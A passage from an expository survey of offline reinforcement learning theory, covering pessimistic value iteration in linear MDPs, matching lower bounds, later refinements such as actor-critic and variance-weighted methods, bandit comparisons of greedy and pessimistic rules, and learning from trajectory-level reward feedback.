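With a bonus, the bound depends on $U(\hat\pi)$, the uncertainty along the learned policy's own path. An online learner reduces this uncertainty by following the path, as the determinant argument showed. An offline learner never follows $\hat\pi$, so $U(\hat\pi)$ can stay large however much computation the learner does. The bound for plain regression also contains $U(\hat\pi)$. Because $\hat\pi$ could turn out to be any policy, theorems about plain regression had to assume that the data cover every policy. The penalty removes $U(\hat\pi)$ from the bound.

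The proof also implies that $\hat V_1$ at the starting state is a lower confidence bound, computable from the data, on the value of the learned policy, because $\hat V_1-J(\hat\pi)$ equals the spurious correlation and is at most zero. Since the proof doesn't use the optimality of $\pi^*$, the inequality $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le2U(\pi)$ holds simultaneously for every policy $\pi$. If the data cover the optimal policy badly but some decent policy well, PEVI performs close to the decent one or better.

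The bound can be loose. In the two-step example, where B is optimal, the expected penalty along B's path is $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.05=0.365$. The theorem bounds the loss by twice that, 0.73, but the actual loss was 0.08.

### The guarantee for linear MDPs

For a linear MDP it remains to choose $\beta$ so that the elliptical penalty is valid. Jin, Yang and Wang show that $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHn/\delta)}$ suffice, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

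$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big].$$

The theorem makes no assumption about coverage. If the data are poor, it still holds, but the right-hand side is large.

In a finite MDP with one coordinate per state-action pair, the norm is $1/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs at step $h$. Suppose transitions are deterministic, $H=3$, and the three pairs on the optimal path occur 99, 99 and 24 times. The sum is then $0.1+0.1+0.2=0.4$. Adding a million trajectories of terrible decisions elsewhere would not change the sum. Jin, Yang and Wang call this an oracle property because the bound adapts to the optimal path even though the learner does not know that path. PEVI can therefore do much better than the people who produced the data, provided they made the right decision often enough at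 each step, even if no single person made all of the right decisions.

They also interpret the norm in Bayesian terms. If the weights have a standard normal prior and the regression noise is normal with variance 1, then after seeing the data the prediction $\phi^\top w$ has standard deviation $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. One more observation in direction $\phi$ would add $\tfrac12\log(1+\|\phi\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}})$ units of information about the weights. The penalty is therefore large where another data point would be most informative, which is where an online learner would go to collect data.

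Neural networks have no fixed feature map from which to compute $\Lambda_h$, so Bai and colleagues instead train several Q-functions and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the penalty. They prove that in a linear MDP this approximates the elliptical penalty. For neural networks, they found that penalising the targets of logged transitions was not enough, and that they also had to sample actions from outside the data and lower their values directly.

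To get a rate in $n$, one has to say how well the data cover the optimal policy. Let $\Sigma_h^*=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi(s_h,a_h)\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top]$, and suppose that with high probability $\Lambda_h\succeq I+c^\dagger n\,\Sigma_h^*$ at every step for some constant $c^\dagger>0$. (The symbol $\succeq$ means that the left matrix is at least as large as the right one in every direction.) In other words, the $n$ logged trajectories are worth at least $c^\dagger n$ trajectories of the optimal policy, so $1/c^\dagger$ acts as a concentrability coefficient for that policy alone. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_h^*$, then

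$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_h^*\Lambda_h^{-1})}\le\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\lambda_j}{1+c^\dagger n\lambda_j}}\le\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^\dagger n}} .$$

Summing over $H$ steps and multiplying by $2\beta$, which is of order $dH$, gives a suboptimality of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^2}{\sqrt n}$$

up to logarithms and a factor $1/\sqrt{c^\dagger}$. If the optimal policy only ever visits $r$ of the $d$ feature directions, $\sqrt r$ replaces $\sqrt d$ in the last step, and for constant $r$ the rate improves to $dH^2/\sqrt n$. The general rate equals the average regret of the optimistic algorithm, so in this analysis a learner with well-chosen fixed data pays no more than one that collects its own. Jin, Yang and Wang derive the same order under the older assumption that the behaviour policy explores every feature direction.

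These rates describe how the problem scales and are unsuitable for planning a study. With $d=10$ and $H=20$, returns lie between 0 and 20. If all constants and logarithms are set to 1, guaranteeing suboptimality below 1 takes $d^3H^4=160$ million trajectories. The penalty is also very conservative in this setting. With $\beta=200$, it exceeds 20, and so cancels any estimate, for any state-action pair with fewer than 100 effective samples.

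### The lower bound

Part of this cost is unavoidable. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that for any offline algorithm there are a linear MDP and a dataset on which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}}\right]\ \ge\ c$$

for a constant $c>0$ that does not depend on $d$, $H$ or $n$. The denominator is the same sum of norms as in PEVI's guarantee.

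The hard problem has three states. From the starting state, each action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The process never leaves the state it reaches, so only the first action matters. In one version of the problem, action 1 reaches the good state with probability $p^*$ and every other action reaches it with a smaller probability $p$. The other version swaps actions 1 and 2. A policy that picks the wrong action loses $(p^*-p)(H-1)$ in expected reward. If $p^*-p$ is about as large as the sampling error, no procedure can reliably tell the two versions apart, and any policy must do badly in at least one of them.

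Suppose the dataset contains 100 trials each of actions 1 and 2, with $p=0.50$ and $p^*=0.55$. The difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard deviation of about 0.07, larger than the true difference of 0.05, so the worse action has the higher observed frequency about one time in four. With $H=21$, the loss from each such mistake is $0.05\times20=1$, so the expected loss is about 0.25. A penalty does not help here because both actions have the same amount of data.

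The abstract of the PEVI paper calls pessimism "minimax optimal", meaning that no other method has better worst-case performance. This is true up to factors of $d$ and $H$. The upper bound is $2\beta$ times the sum of norms and the lower bound is a constant times the same sum, so they differ by a factor of order $dH$, ignoring logarithms. The lower bound proves that the sum of norms along the optimal path is the right measure of worst-case difficulty, and that every algorithm needs data that covers that path. It does not prove that the multiplier has to be as large as $dH$. At $d=10$ and $H=20$, the gap is a factor of 200 in suboptimality, which corresponds to a factor of 40,000 in the number of trajectories because suboptimality shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

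### The cost of reusing the data

One factor of $\sqrt d$ in the multiplier comes from the way PEVI uses its data. Fix a function $V$ of the next state with values between 0 and $H-1$. At step $h$ the regression noise is

$$\varepsilon_i(V)=r_h^i+V(s_{h+1}^i)-(\mathbb B_hV)(s_h^i,a_h^i),$$

which has mean zero given the past and never exceeds $H$ in size. The self-normalized bound applies with $\rho=H$ and gives a multiplier of order $\sqrt d\,H$.

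But $\hat V_{h+1}$ is not a fixed function. The learner fitted it to the later steps of the same trajectories, beginning at the very states $s_{h+1}^i$ whose values now enter the regression at step $h$. Given $\hat V_{h+1}$, the noise need not have mean zero any more, and the bound does not apply. Jin, Wang and colleagues had met the same obstacle in the online algorithm. Their solution, which Jin, Yang and Wang adopt, is to prove the bound for every function that the algorithm could possibly produce. All of these functions have the form

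$$V(s)=\max_a\ \operatorname{clip}\Big(\phi(s,a)^\top w-\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big),$$

where "clip" stands for the truncation, $w$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $\Lambda$ is a $d\times d$ matrix.

There are infinitely many such functions, so the proof replaces them with a finite list that contains a close approximation to each one. The logarithm of the list's length is at most of order $d$ for the choice of $w$ plus $d^2$ for the choice of $\Lambda$, times logarithmic factors. For the bound to hold for the whole list with probability $1-\delta$, its failure probability for each function can be only $\delta$ divided by the list's length. This turns the term $\log(1/\delta)$ in the self-normalized bound into one of order $d^2$, which outweighs the existing $d$ term. The square root therefore grows from $\sqrt d$ to $d$, and $\beta$ from order $\sqrt d\,H$ to order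 $dH$. The penalty causes this increase. Without it, the value functions would depend on $w$ alone, the logarithm of the list's length would be of order $d$, and $\beta$ would remain of order $\sqrt d\,H$.

Using each trajectory only once avoids the extra factor. Jin, Yang and Wang analyse a version of PEVI that splits the $n$ trajectories into $H$ equal groups and uses a different group for each step. The earliest trajectories go to step $H$ and the latest to step 1. $\hat V_{h+1}$ is therefore fixed before the data for step $h$ arrive, even if whoever collects the data reacts to earlier results. A multiplier of order $\sqrt d\,H$ is then enough. They introduced this splitting for kernel methods, where the feature vector can have infinitely many coordinates and the list of functions may be far too long.

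The drawback is that each regression uses only $n/H$ trajectories, which makes the elliptical norms larger by a factor of about $\sqrt H$. Under good coverage, the rate becomes $dH^{5/2}/\sqrt n$ instead of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$, so splitting tightens the bound when the horizon is shorter than the feature dimension. With $d=100$ and $H=10$, it cuts the bound to about a third, and with $d=10$ and $H=100$, it makes the bound about three times as large.

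## 2021 to 2026: smaller penalties, and doubts about whether they are needed

In 2020, the upper bound for PEVI and the corresponding lower bound differed by a factor of order $dH$. Over the next two years, researchers closed most of that gap. Some applied one penalty to a whole policy instead of a separate penalty to every state and action, and others gave noisy observations less weight in the regression. Meanwhile, a group working on bandits found that an offline learner does not need a penalty to meet the usual worst-case standard.

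### One penalty for a whole policy

Suppose the regression at step $h$ returns weights $\hat w_h$ when the correct weights are $w_h$. For the value of one fixed policy $\pi$, only the average error along the policy's path matters:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top(\hat w_h-w_h)\big]=(\bar\phi_h^\pi)^\top(\hat w_h-w_h),\qquad \bar\phi_h^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)] .$$

Applying the confidence bound to the mean feature vector $\bar\phi_h^\pi$ gives a margin of $\beta\|\bar\phi_h^\pi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. PEVI bounds the error in each state separately and then averages the margins. A norm is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality PEVI's margin is never the smaller one:

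$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]\big\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big].$$

The norm of the mean feature vector can be much smaller than the average norm. In the example with two actions tried 100 and 4 times, $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(101,5)$. Suppose a policy splits its time equally between the feature vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Each vector has norm 0.32, so the average norm is also 0.32. The mean feature vector is $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$, and its norm is $\sqrt{1/202}\approx0.07$. The learner knows little about the second weight, but the value of this policy does not depend on it. An error in that weight raises the estimate for one vector and lowers it for the other by the same amount.

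A finite MDP with one coordinate per state-action pair behaves similarly. If a policy visits 100 states equally often, and the data contain 100 observations of its action in each, each of these pairs has a norm of about 0.1. The mean feature vector, with 100 entries of 0.01, has a norm of about 0.01 because the errors in different states mostly average out.

PEVI can't use this, because its greedy step compares actions one state at a time and needs a valid lower bound in each state. To get the smaller margin, a learner has to evaluate whole policies. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) does this by alternating between a critic, which computes a lower bound on the value of the current policy, and an actor, which changes the policy to raise that bound.

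The critic works by perturbing the regression weights. In a problem with a single step, it considers every weight vector $\hat w+\xi$ with $\|\xi\|_{\Lambda}\le\alpha$ and takes the worst one for the policy in question:

$$\min_{\|\xi\|_\Lambda\le\alpha}\ (\bar\phi^\pi)^\top(\hat w+\xi)=(\bar\phi^\pi)^\top\hat w-\alpha\,\|\bar\phi^\pi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} .$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality at $\xi=-\alpha\Lambda^{-1}\bar\phi^\pi/\|\bar\phi^\pi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. The penalty is therefore an elliptical norm again, but of the mean feature vector. With $H$ steps, each step has its own perturbation $\xi_h$, which changes the regression targets of the step before. The critic minimises the estimated value at the starting state over all the perturbations jointly. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. The result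 is a lower bound only at the starting state, whereas PEVI's estimates are lower bounds everywhere.

The actor then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns a random mixture of the $T$ policies. If returns are scaled to be at most 1 and there are $A$ actions, the guarantee in a linear MDP is

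$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\alpha\sum_{h=1}^H\|\bar\phi_h^\pi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}+4H\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{T}}$$

for all comparison policies $\pi$ at once, with high probability and with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms. The last term depends on computing time and not on the amount of data. It can be expensive to remove. With $H=20$ and ten actions, it takes about 1.5 million rounds to bring this term down to 0.1, and each round solves a cone program.

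For returns between 0 and $H$, the main term becomes $\sqrt d\,H\sum_h\|\bar\phi_h^\pi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, compared with $dH\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ for PEVI. Even when Jensen's inequality gives no improvement, the multiplier is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the same bound needs only $1/d$ as many trajectories. The critic's Q-functions stay linear, which avoids the extra $\sqrt d$ that PEVI incurs by including its penalty in every value function. The proof has to account for only $d$ critic weights and $d$ actor weights per step.

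Zanette and colleagues also prove that, with returns again at most 1 and $n$ large enough, there are linear MDPs on which any algorithm loses at least a constant times $\sqrt d\sum_h\|\bar\phi_h^\pi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. This lower bound shows that their algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They attribute a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the closed gap to the better algorithm and the rest to the better lower bound.

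### Pessimism over functions that fit the Bellman equation

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise at the starting state only, but for any class of candidate Q-functions, not just linear ones. They work with discounted problems, which have no last step and in which each later reward counts for less by a factor $\gamma<1$. For each policy $\pi$, their learner keeps the set $\mathcal F_\pi$ of candidates that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. The test for membership uses the loss

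$$L(f',f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f'(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)\big)^2,$$

where $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$ is a logged transition and $f(s',\pi)$ averages $f(s',\cdot)$ over the actions of $\pi$. A candidate $f$ passes if $L(f,f)-\min_{f'}L(f',f)$ is small. The subtraction is necessary because the next state is random, so even the true Q-function has a positive loss $L(f,f)$.

The learner scores each policy by the lowest value that any surviving candidate assigns to it at the starting state $s_1$, and returns the policy with the highest score. As long as the true Q-function of every policy survives its own test,

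$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\hat\pi}}f(s_1,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi).$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The remaining term is the disagreement among the surviving candidates about the comparison policy $\pi$, which is small if the data cover $\pi$.

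With linear functions and a small set of actions, Xie and colleagues also need $d$ times fewer samples than PEVI. Their linear bound still averages the norms of individual feature vectors, so it does not include the gain from Jensen's inequality. The method as stated is also hard to compute because it requires a search over all policies. They give an efficient variant, but its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ for linear functions and $n^{-1/5}$ for general ones, so halving the bound takes 8 or 32 times as much data, instead of 4.

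### Weighting the data by their noise

PEVI's multiplier includes a factor of $H$ because the noise in a regression target can be as large as $H$. The noise is usually much smaller, and it varies across states and actions. In *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) argue that transitions with less predictable outcomes are less reliable evidence and should get less weight.

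Suppose 100 observations share the same feature vector, and the noise has variance 1 in half of them and 100 in the other half. The plain average has a standard deviation of 0.71. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.14. A plain average would need about 25 times as much data to match that. Discarding the noisy half and averaging the rest would do almost as well as weighting.

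In the MDP, the learner replaces the ridge regression at step $h$ with

$$\hat w_h=\arg\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-\phi_i^\top w)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}+\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad \Lambda_h^\sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\phi_i\phi_i^\top}{\hat\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i^2$ estimates the variance of the next value. That variance equals $\mathbb{E}[V^2]-(\mathbb{E}[V])^2$, and in a linear MDP both expectations are linear in the features. Two more ridge regressions on a separate set of trajectories therefore provide the estimate, which the algorithm never lets fall below 1.

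After division by $\hat\sigma_i$ the noise has variance of about 1, and a version of the self-normalized bound that uses the variance gives a multiplier of order $\sqrt d$ with no factor of $H$. The resulting bound on suboptimality is of order

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}}\Big].$$

The horizon now enters the bound through the matrix. Since the variances never exceed $H^2$, the bound is, up to constants, at most $\sqrt d\,H$ times the sum of ordinary norms.

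The size of the improvement depends on the problem. In a finite MDP with deterministic rewards, the variances of the next value along the optimal policy's path add up to the variance of its return, which is at most $H^2/4$. For $H=20$, the average variance per step is therefore at most 5, whereas PEVI's multiplier allows for noise of size 20, or a variance of 400. The dependence on the horizon improves from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$. The gain is larger if most transitions are deterministic. Yin and colleagues point out that, if one ignores the floor of 1 on the variances, the main term disappears in a fully deterministic system and the rate becomes $1/n$.

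However, Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a gap in that proof. It ignores the dependence between $\hat V_{h+1}$ and the data at step $h$, which is the reason for PEVI's extra $\sqrt d$. Assuming that the data at different steps are independent would repair the proof, but real trajectories do not satisfy that assumption.

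Xiong and colleagues get the same bound without it. In the proof, they split the estimated value function into two parts:

$$\hat V_{h+1}=V_{h+1}^*+\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}^*\big).$$

The optimal value function $V_{h+1}^*$ is unknown but does not depend on the data, so the self-normalized bound applies to it directly, with a multiplier of order $\sqrt d\,H$. The remainder does depend on the data and still carries the larger factor, but it shrinks as $n$ grows, and its contribution is negligible for large $n$. PEVI therefore has a better guarantee than Jin, Yang and Wang proved, with no change except a multiplier smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Adding variance weights then gives the bound above. Xiong and colleagues compute these weights from value estimates obtained by running the unweighted algorithm on a separate dataset, so the weights do not depend on the data in the main regression.

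The argument needs data that cover every feature direction. Let $\nu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ under the behaviour policy across all steps. It must be positive and can't exceed $1/d$. The guarantee with the smaller multiplier holds once $n$ is at least of order $d^2H^2/\nu$, and the guarantee with variance weights holds once $n$ is at least of order $d^2H^6/\nu$.

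| Method | Bound on suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PEVI, as in Jin, Yang and Wang | $dH\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ | none on coverage |
| Actor-critic of Zanette and colleagues | $\sqrt d\,H\sum_h\lVert\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\phi\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ | finite set of actions |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism of Xie and colleagues | $\sqrt d\,H\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ | small set of actions; search over all policies |
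| PEVI with the smaller multiplier of Xiong and colleagues | $\sqrt d\,H\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ | all feature directions covered; $n\gtrsim d^2H^2/\nu$ |
| Variance-weighted PEVI of Xiong and colleagues | $\sqrt d\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi\rVert_{(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}}$ | all feature directions covered; $n\gtrsim d^2H^6/\nu$ |

With $d=10$, $H=20$ and all constants set to 1, PEVI needed 160 million trajectories to guarantee a suboptimality below 1. The smaller multiplier reduces this to 16 million. Variance weights would reduce it by up to another factor of 20 in a finite MDP, but their guarantee holds only with at least 64 billion trajectories, even with the best possible coverage. With that much data, PEVI's original bound is already 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 20. The result therefore identifies the best rate for very large datasets and has little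 bearing on ordinary ones.

Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as their variance-weighted upper bound, for $n$ at least of order $d^4$. So no later method can improve on the upper bound in the worst case by more than constants and logarithms.

### Why linear value functions are not enough

All these methods assume more than linear value functions. Zanette and colleagues rank three assumptions. The strongest is the linear MDP, in which reward plus expected next value is linear in the features for any function of the next state used as the next value. A weaker assumption, Bellman restricted closedness, requires this only when the next value comes from a linear Q-function and a policy of the kind the actor uses. The weakest is that the true Q-function of every policy is linear.

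PEVI needs the strongest assumption because its penalty makes the estimated value functions nonlinear. The actor-critic method needs only the middle one because its Q-functions remain linear, and Bellman-consistent pessimism relies on a similar condition. Penalising whole policies therefore works on a wider range of problems, as well as making the penalty smaller.

The weakest assumption is not enough for any method. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) that merely estimating the value of a given policy can require exponentially many samples in the horizon, even if every policy has a linear Q-function and the data cover all feature directions well. With $H=1$ the problem is ordinary regression and needs only a moderate number of samples, so the difficulty comes from chaining regressions together. They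 call the underlying problem geometric error amplification.

An example with one feature illustrates this. Every step has two actions, with features 1/2 and 1, and all mean rewards are zero, so every Q-function is linear with weight 0. The data contain only the first action, and the goal is to evaluate the policy that always takes the second. If the estimated weight at step $h+1$ is $\hat w_{h+1}$, the estimated next value is also $\hat w_{h+1}$, because the second action has feature 1. The regression at step $h$ fits this value using an action with feature 1/2, so $\hat w_h=2\hat w_{h+1}$. An error of 0.001 at step 20 becomes an error of more than 500 at step 1. Truncating the estimate to the possible range would not make it useful.

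This cannot happen in a linear MDP, because the transition probabilities out of a state-action pair must sum to 1 and are proportional to the single feature. If they sum to 1 for the action with feature 1/2, they would sum to 2 for the action with feature 1. The example only shows how backward regression fails, whereas the theorem of Wang, Foster and Kakade applies to every algorithm.

Choosing a policy is just as hard. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Andrea Zanette constructed problems with linear Q-functions in which an offline learner needs exponentially many samples to do better than a random policy. Offline learning can be exponentially harder than online learning in this setting.

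As of 2026, the leading rate for linear MDPs with observed rewards is settled for large datasets that cover every feature direction. With poorer coverage and a finite set of actions, the actor-critic method is efficient and lacks only the improvement from variance weights. Two 2026 papers address questions that the linear MDP leaves open. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) concerns learners that can approximate the optimal Q-function but have data on only some policies. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) concerns the different definitions of coverage used when estimating a policy's value with linear features.

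### Greedy and optimistic rules on fixed data

Smaller penalties raise the question of whether the best penalty might be zero. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this in bandits, where the learner has $N_i$ observations of each action $i$ and must choose one action for good. They compared all rules that pick the action with the highest value of

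$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive one an optimistic rule, and $\alpha=0$ the greedy rule.

Take two actions tried 100 and 4 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, and let one have a mean of 0.5 and the other a mean of 0. The chance of choosing the worse action depends on which of the two is better:

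| Rule | Often-tried action is better | Rarely tried action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ($\alpha=0$) | 16% | 16% |
| Pessimistic ($\alpha=-1$) | 4% | 42% |
| Optimistic ($\alpha=1$) | 42% | 4% |

Pessimism helps if the data collectors favoured the better action and hurts if they favoured the worse one. Of the three rules, the greedy one has the best worst-case performance here.

Xiao and colleagues prove that such differences are minor by the usual minimax standard. For fixed counts $N_i$ and the least favourable means, every rule loses at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest count, because the data cannot exclude the possibility that the least-tried action is the best one. Every rule with $\alpha$ in a suitable range around zero matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. That range includes pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules, so all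 three are minimax optimal to within that factor.

No rule is best on every problem, either. For any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax optimal rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor. In online learning, by contrast, some algorithms are close to the best possible on every problem.

Despite these results, the rules do not perform equally well in practice. Suppose a random half of ten actions has plentiful data and the other half has almost none. Xiao and colleagues derive an upper bound for each rule, and the pessimistic rule has the better bound for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose that half. The pessimistic rule does well if any good action has plentiful data, while the optimistic rule needs plentiful data on all the bad ones. In simulations with two actions, each rule does better on half the problems, but as the number of actions grows, the pessimistic rule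 does better on nearly all of them.

They also propose a standard by which pessimism is better. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value if that action were known. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio below a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, while the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed any constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The lower bound of Jin, Yang and Wang uses a similar ratio, so they are right to call PEVI minimax optimal in that sense, but the result does not extend to the ordinary worst case.

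### Guarantees relative to a covered policy

The disagreement is therefore about which problems the worst case should include. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, include only problems in which the data cover a good policy. In a bandit, they require the best action to make up at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the data on average, where $C^*$ is a concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy alone.

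Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the greedy rule can fail badly under this condition. For any dataset size from 500 upward, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the data, yet the greedy rule's expected loss is close to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The pessimistic rule's loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Two of those colleagues, Zhu and Jiao, later proved with Jordan that the greedy approach can also fail on comparison data.

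More data alone doesn't fix the greedy rule. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records. The best action accounts for 910 of them and always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of 90 other actions appears once, and gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. At least one of the 90 will almost certainly have given a reward of 1, so the greedy rule picks an action whose expected reward is 0.25 lower than the best action's. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the best action has a lower bound of about 0.42, and an action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial has a lower bound of about −1.46, so the pessimistic rule picks the best action. A larger dataset could have the same problem if it also had more rare actions.

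This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results. The smallest count is 1, so their worst-case bound is larger than the whole range of rewards, and every rule satisfies it. In some other bandits with the same counts, one of the 90 rare actions is best, and the pessimistic rule would do badly. The case for pessimism depends on an assumption about where the data came from. That assumption is reasonable for treatment records from competent doctors, but much less reasonable for data from a process that avoided the good actions.

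Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, defend pessimism on similar grounds in a different setting. In each of $n$ rounds, an adversary sets the rewards and the learner chooses an action, but the learner sees only the reward of an action picked by a fixed behaviour policy $\pi_B$. Dividing each observed reward by the probability of observing it would give an unbiased estimate. They add a small constant to that probability, which biases the estimate downward. With a suitable step size, the total loss relative to a policy $\pi$ is then at most of order $\sqrt{Cn}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C=\sum_a\pi(a)/\pi_B(a)$.

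Without the added constant, the natural bound depends on the least-tried action whatever $\pi$ is. If the behaviour policy takes one action 90 per cent of the time and its rarest action 1 per cent of the time, the pessimistic bound relative to the common action is almost ten times smaller than the unadjusted one. In experiments by Gabbianelli and colleagues, the unadjusted method also sometimes failed to benefit from good coverage. They conclude that pessimism is an effective way to get guarantees that depend on the comparison policy, but they don't claim it is the best approach.

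Even with good coverage, pessimism is not always the best choice. If the best action makes up more than half the data on average, a learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most common action. When the best action's expected share is 80 per cent, this rule has less than a one in a billion chance of picking the wrong action from 100 records. But the error bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate both in such cases and when the best action makes up less than half the data on average.

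That limitation applies to a single bandit. When the learner must choose an action in each of $S\ge2$ situations, the most common action may be right in some and wrong in others. Here the pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate, $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/n}+S/n$ up to logarithms, without knowing $C^*$. When the data come entirely from an optimal policy, $C^*=1$ and the loss shrinks like $1/n$, as it does for a learner that imitates the data.

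## 2020 to 2022: learning when each trajectory carries one label

Every rule compared so far, whether greedy, optimistic or pessimistic, uses a reward recorded after each action. Theorists first dropped this requirement in online learning, where the learner completes a trajectory and then receives a single piece of feedback on the whole trajectory. In 2020 that feedback was a number, and by the end of 2021 it was only a comparison between two trajectories. The confidence bounds from this work hold however the learner chose its actions, so offline learners could use them too, though the algorithms built around the bounds are harder to transfer.

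### The sum of the rewards

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a finite MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner sees every state and action of a trajectory, but only the sum of its rewards. With one coordinate per state-action pair, so that $d=SA$, the summed feature vector $\phi(\tau)=\sum_h\phi(s_h,a_h)$ counts the visits to each pair. If mean rewards do not change from step to step, the total reward of trajectory $i$ is

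$$Y_i=\phi(\tau_i)^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ lists the unknown mean rewards. This is a linear regression again, with one observation per trajectory instead of one per step. Suppose there is one state and no noise. A trajectory that takes action A twice and action B once earns 2.1, and one that takes A once and B twice earns 1.5. Then A must be worth 0.9 and B 0.3. If all trajectories had the same mix of actions, the totals could not separate the two.

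Ridge regression of the totals on the counts gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a matrix $\Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(\tau_i)\phi(\tau_i)^\top$. Each total adds up $H$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, so its noise is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sqrt H/2$. The self-normalized bound then gives $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Lambda\le\beta$ with high probability, where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{dH}$ up to logarithmic factors.

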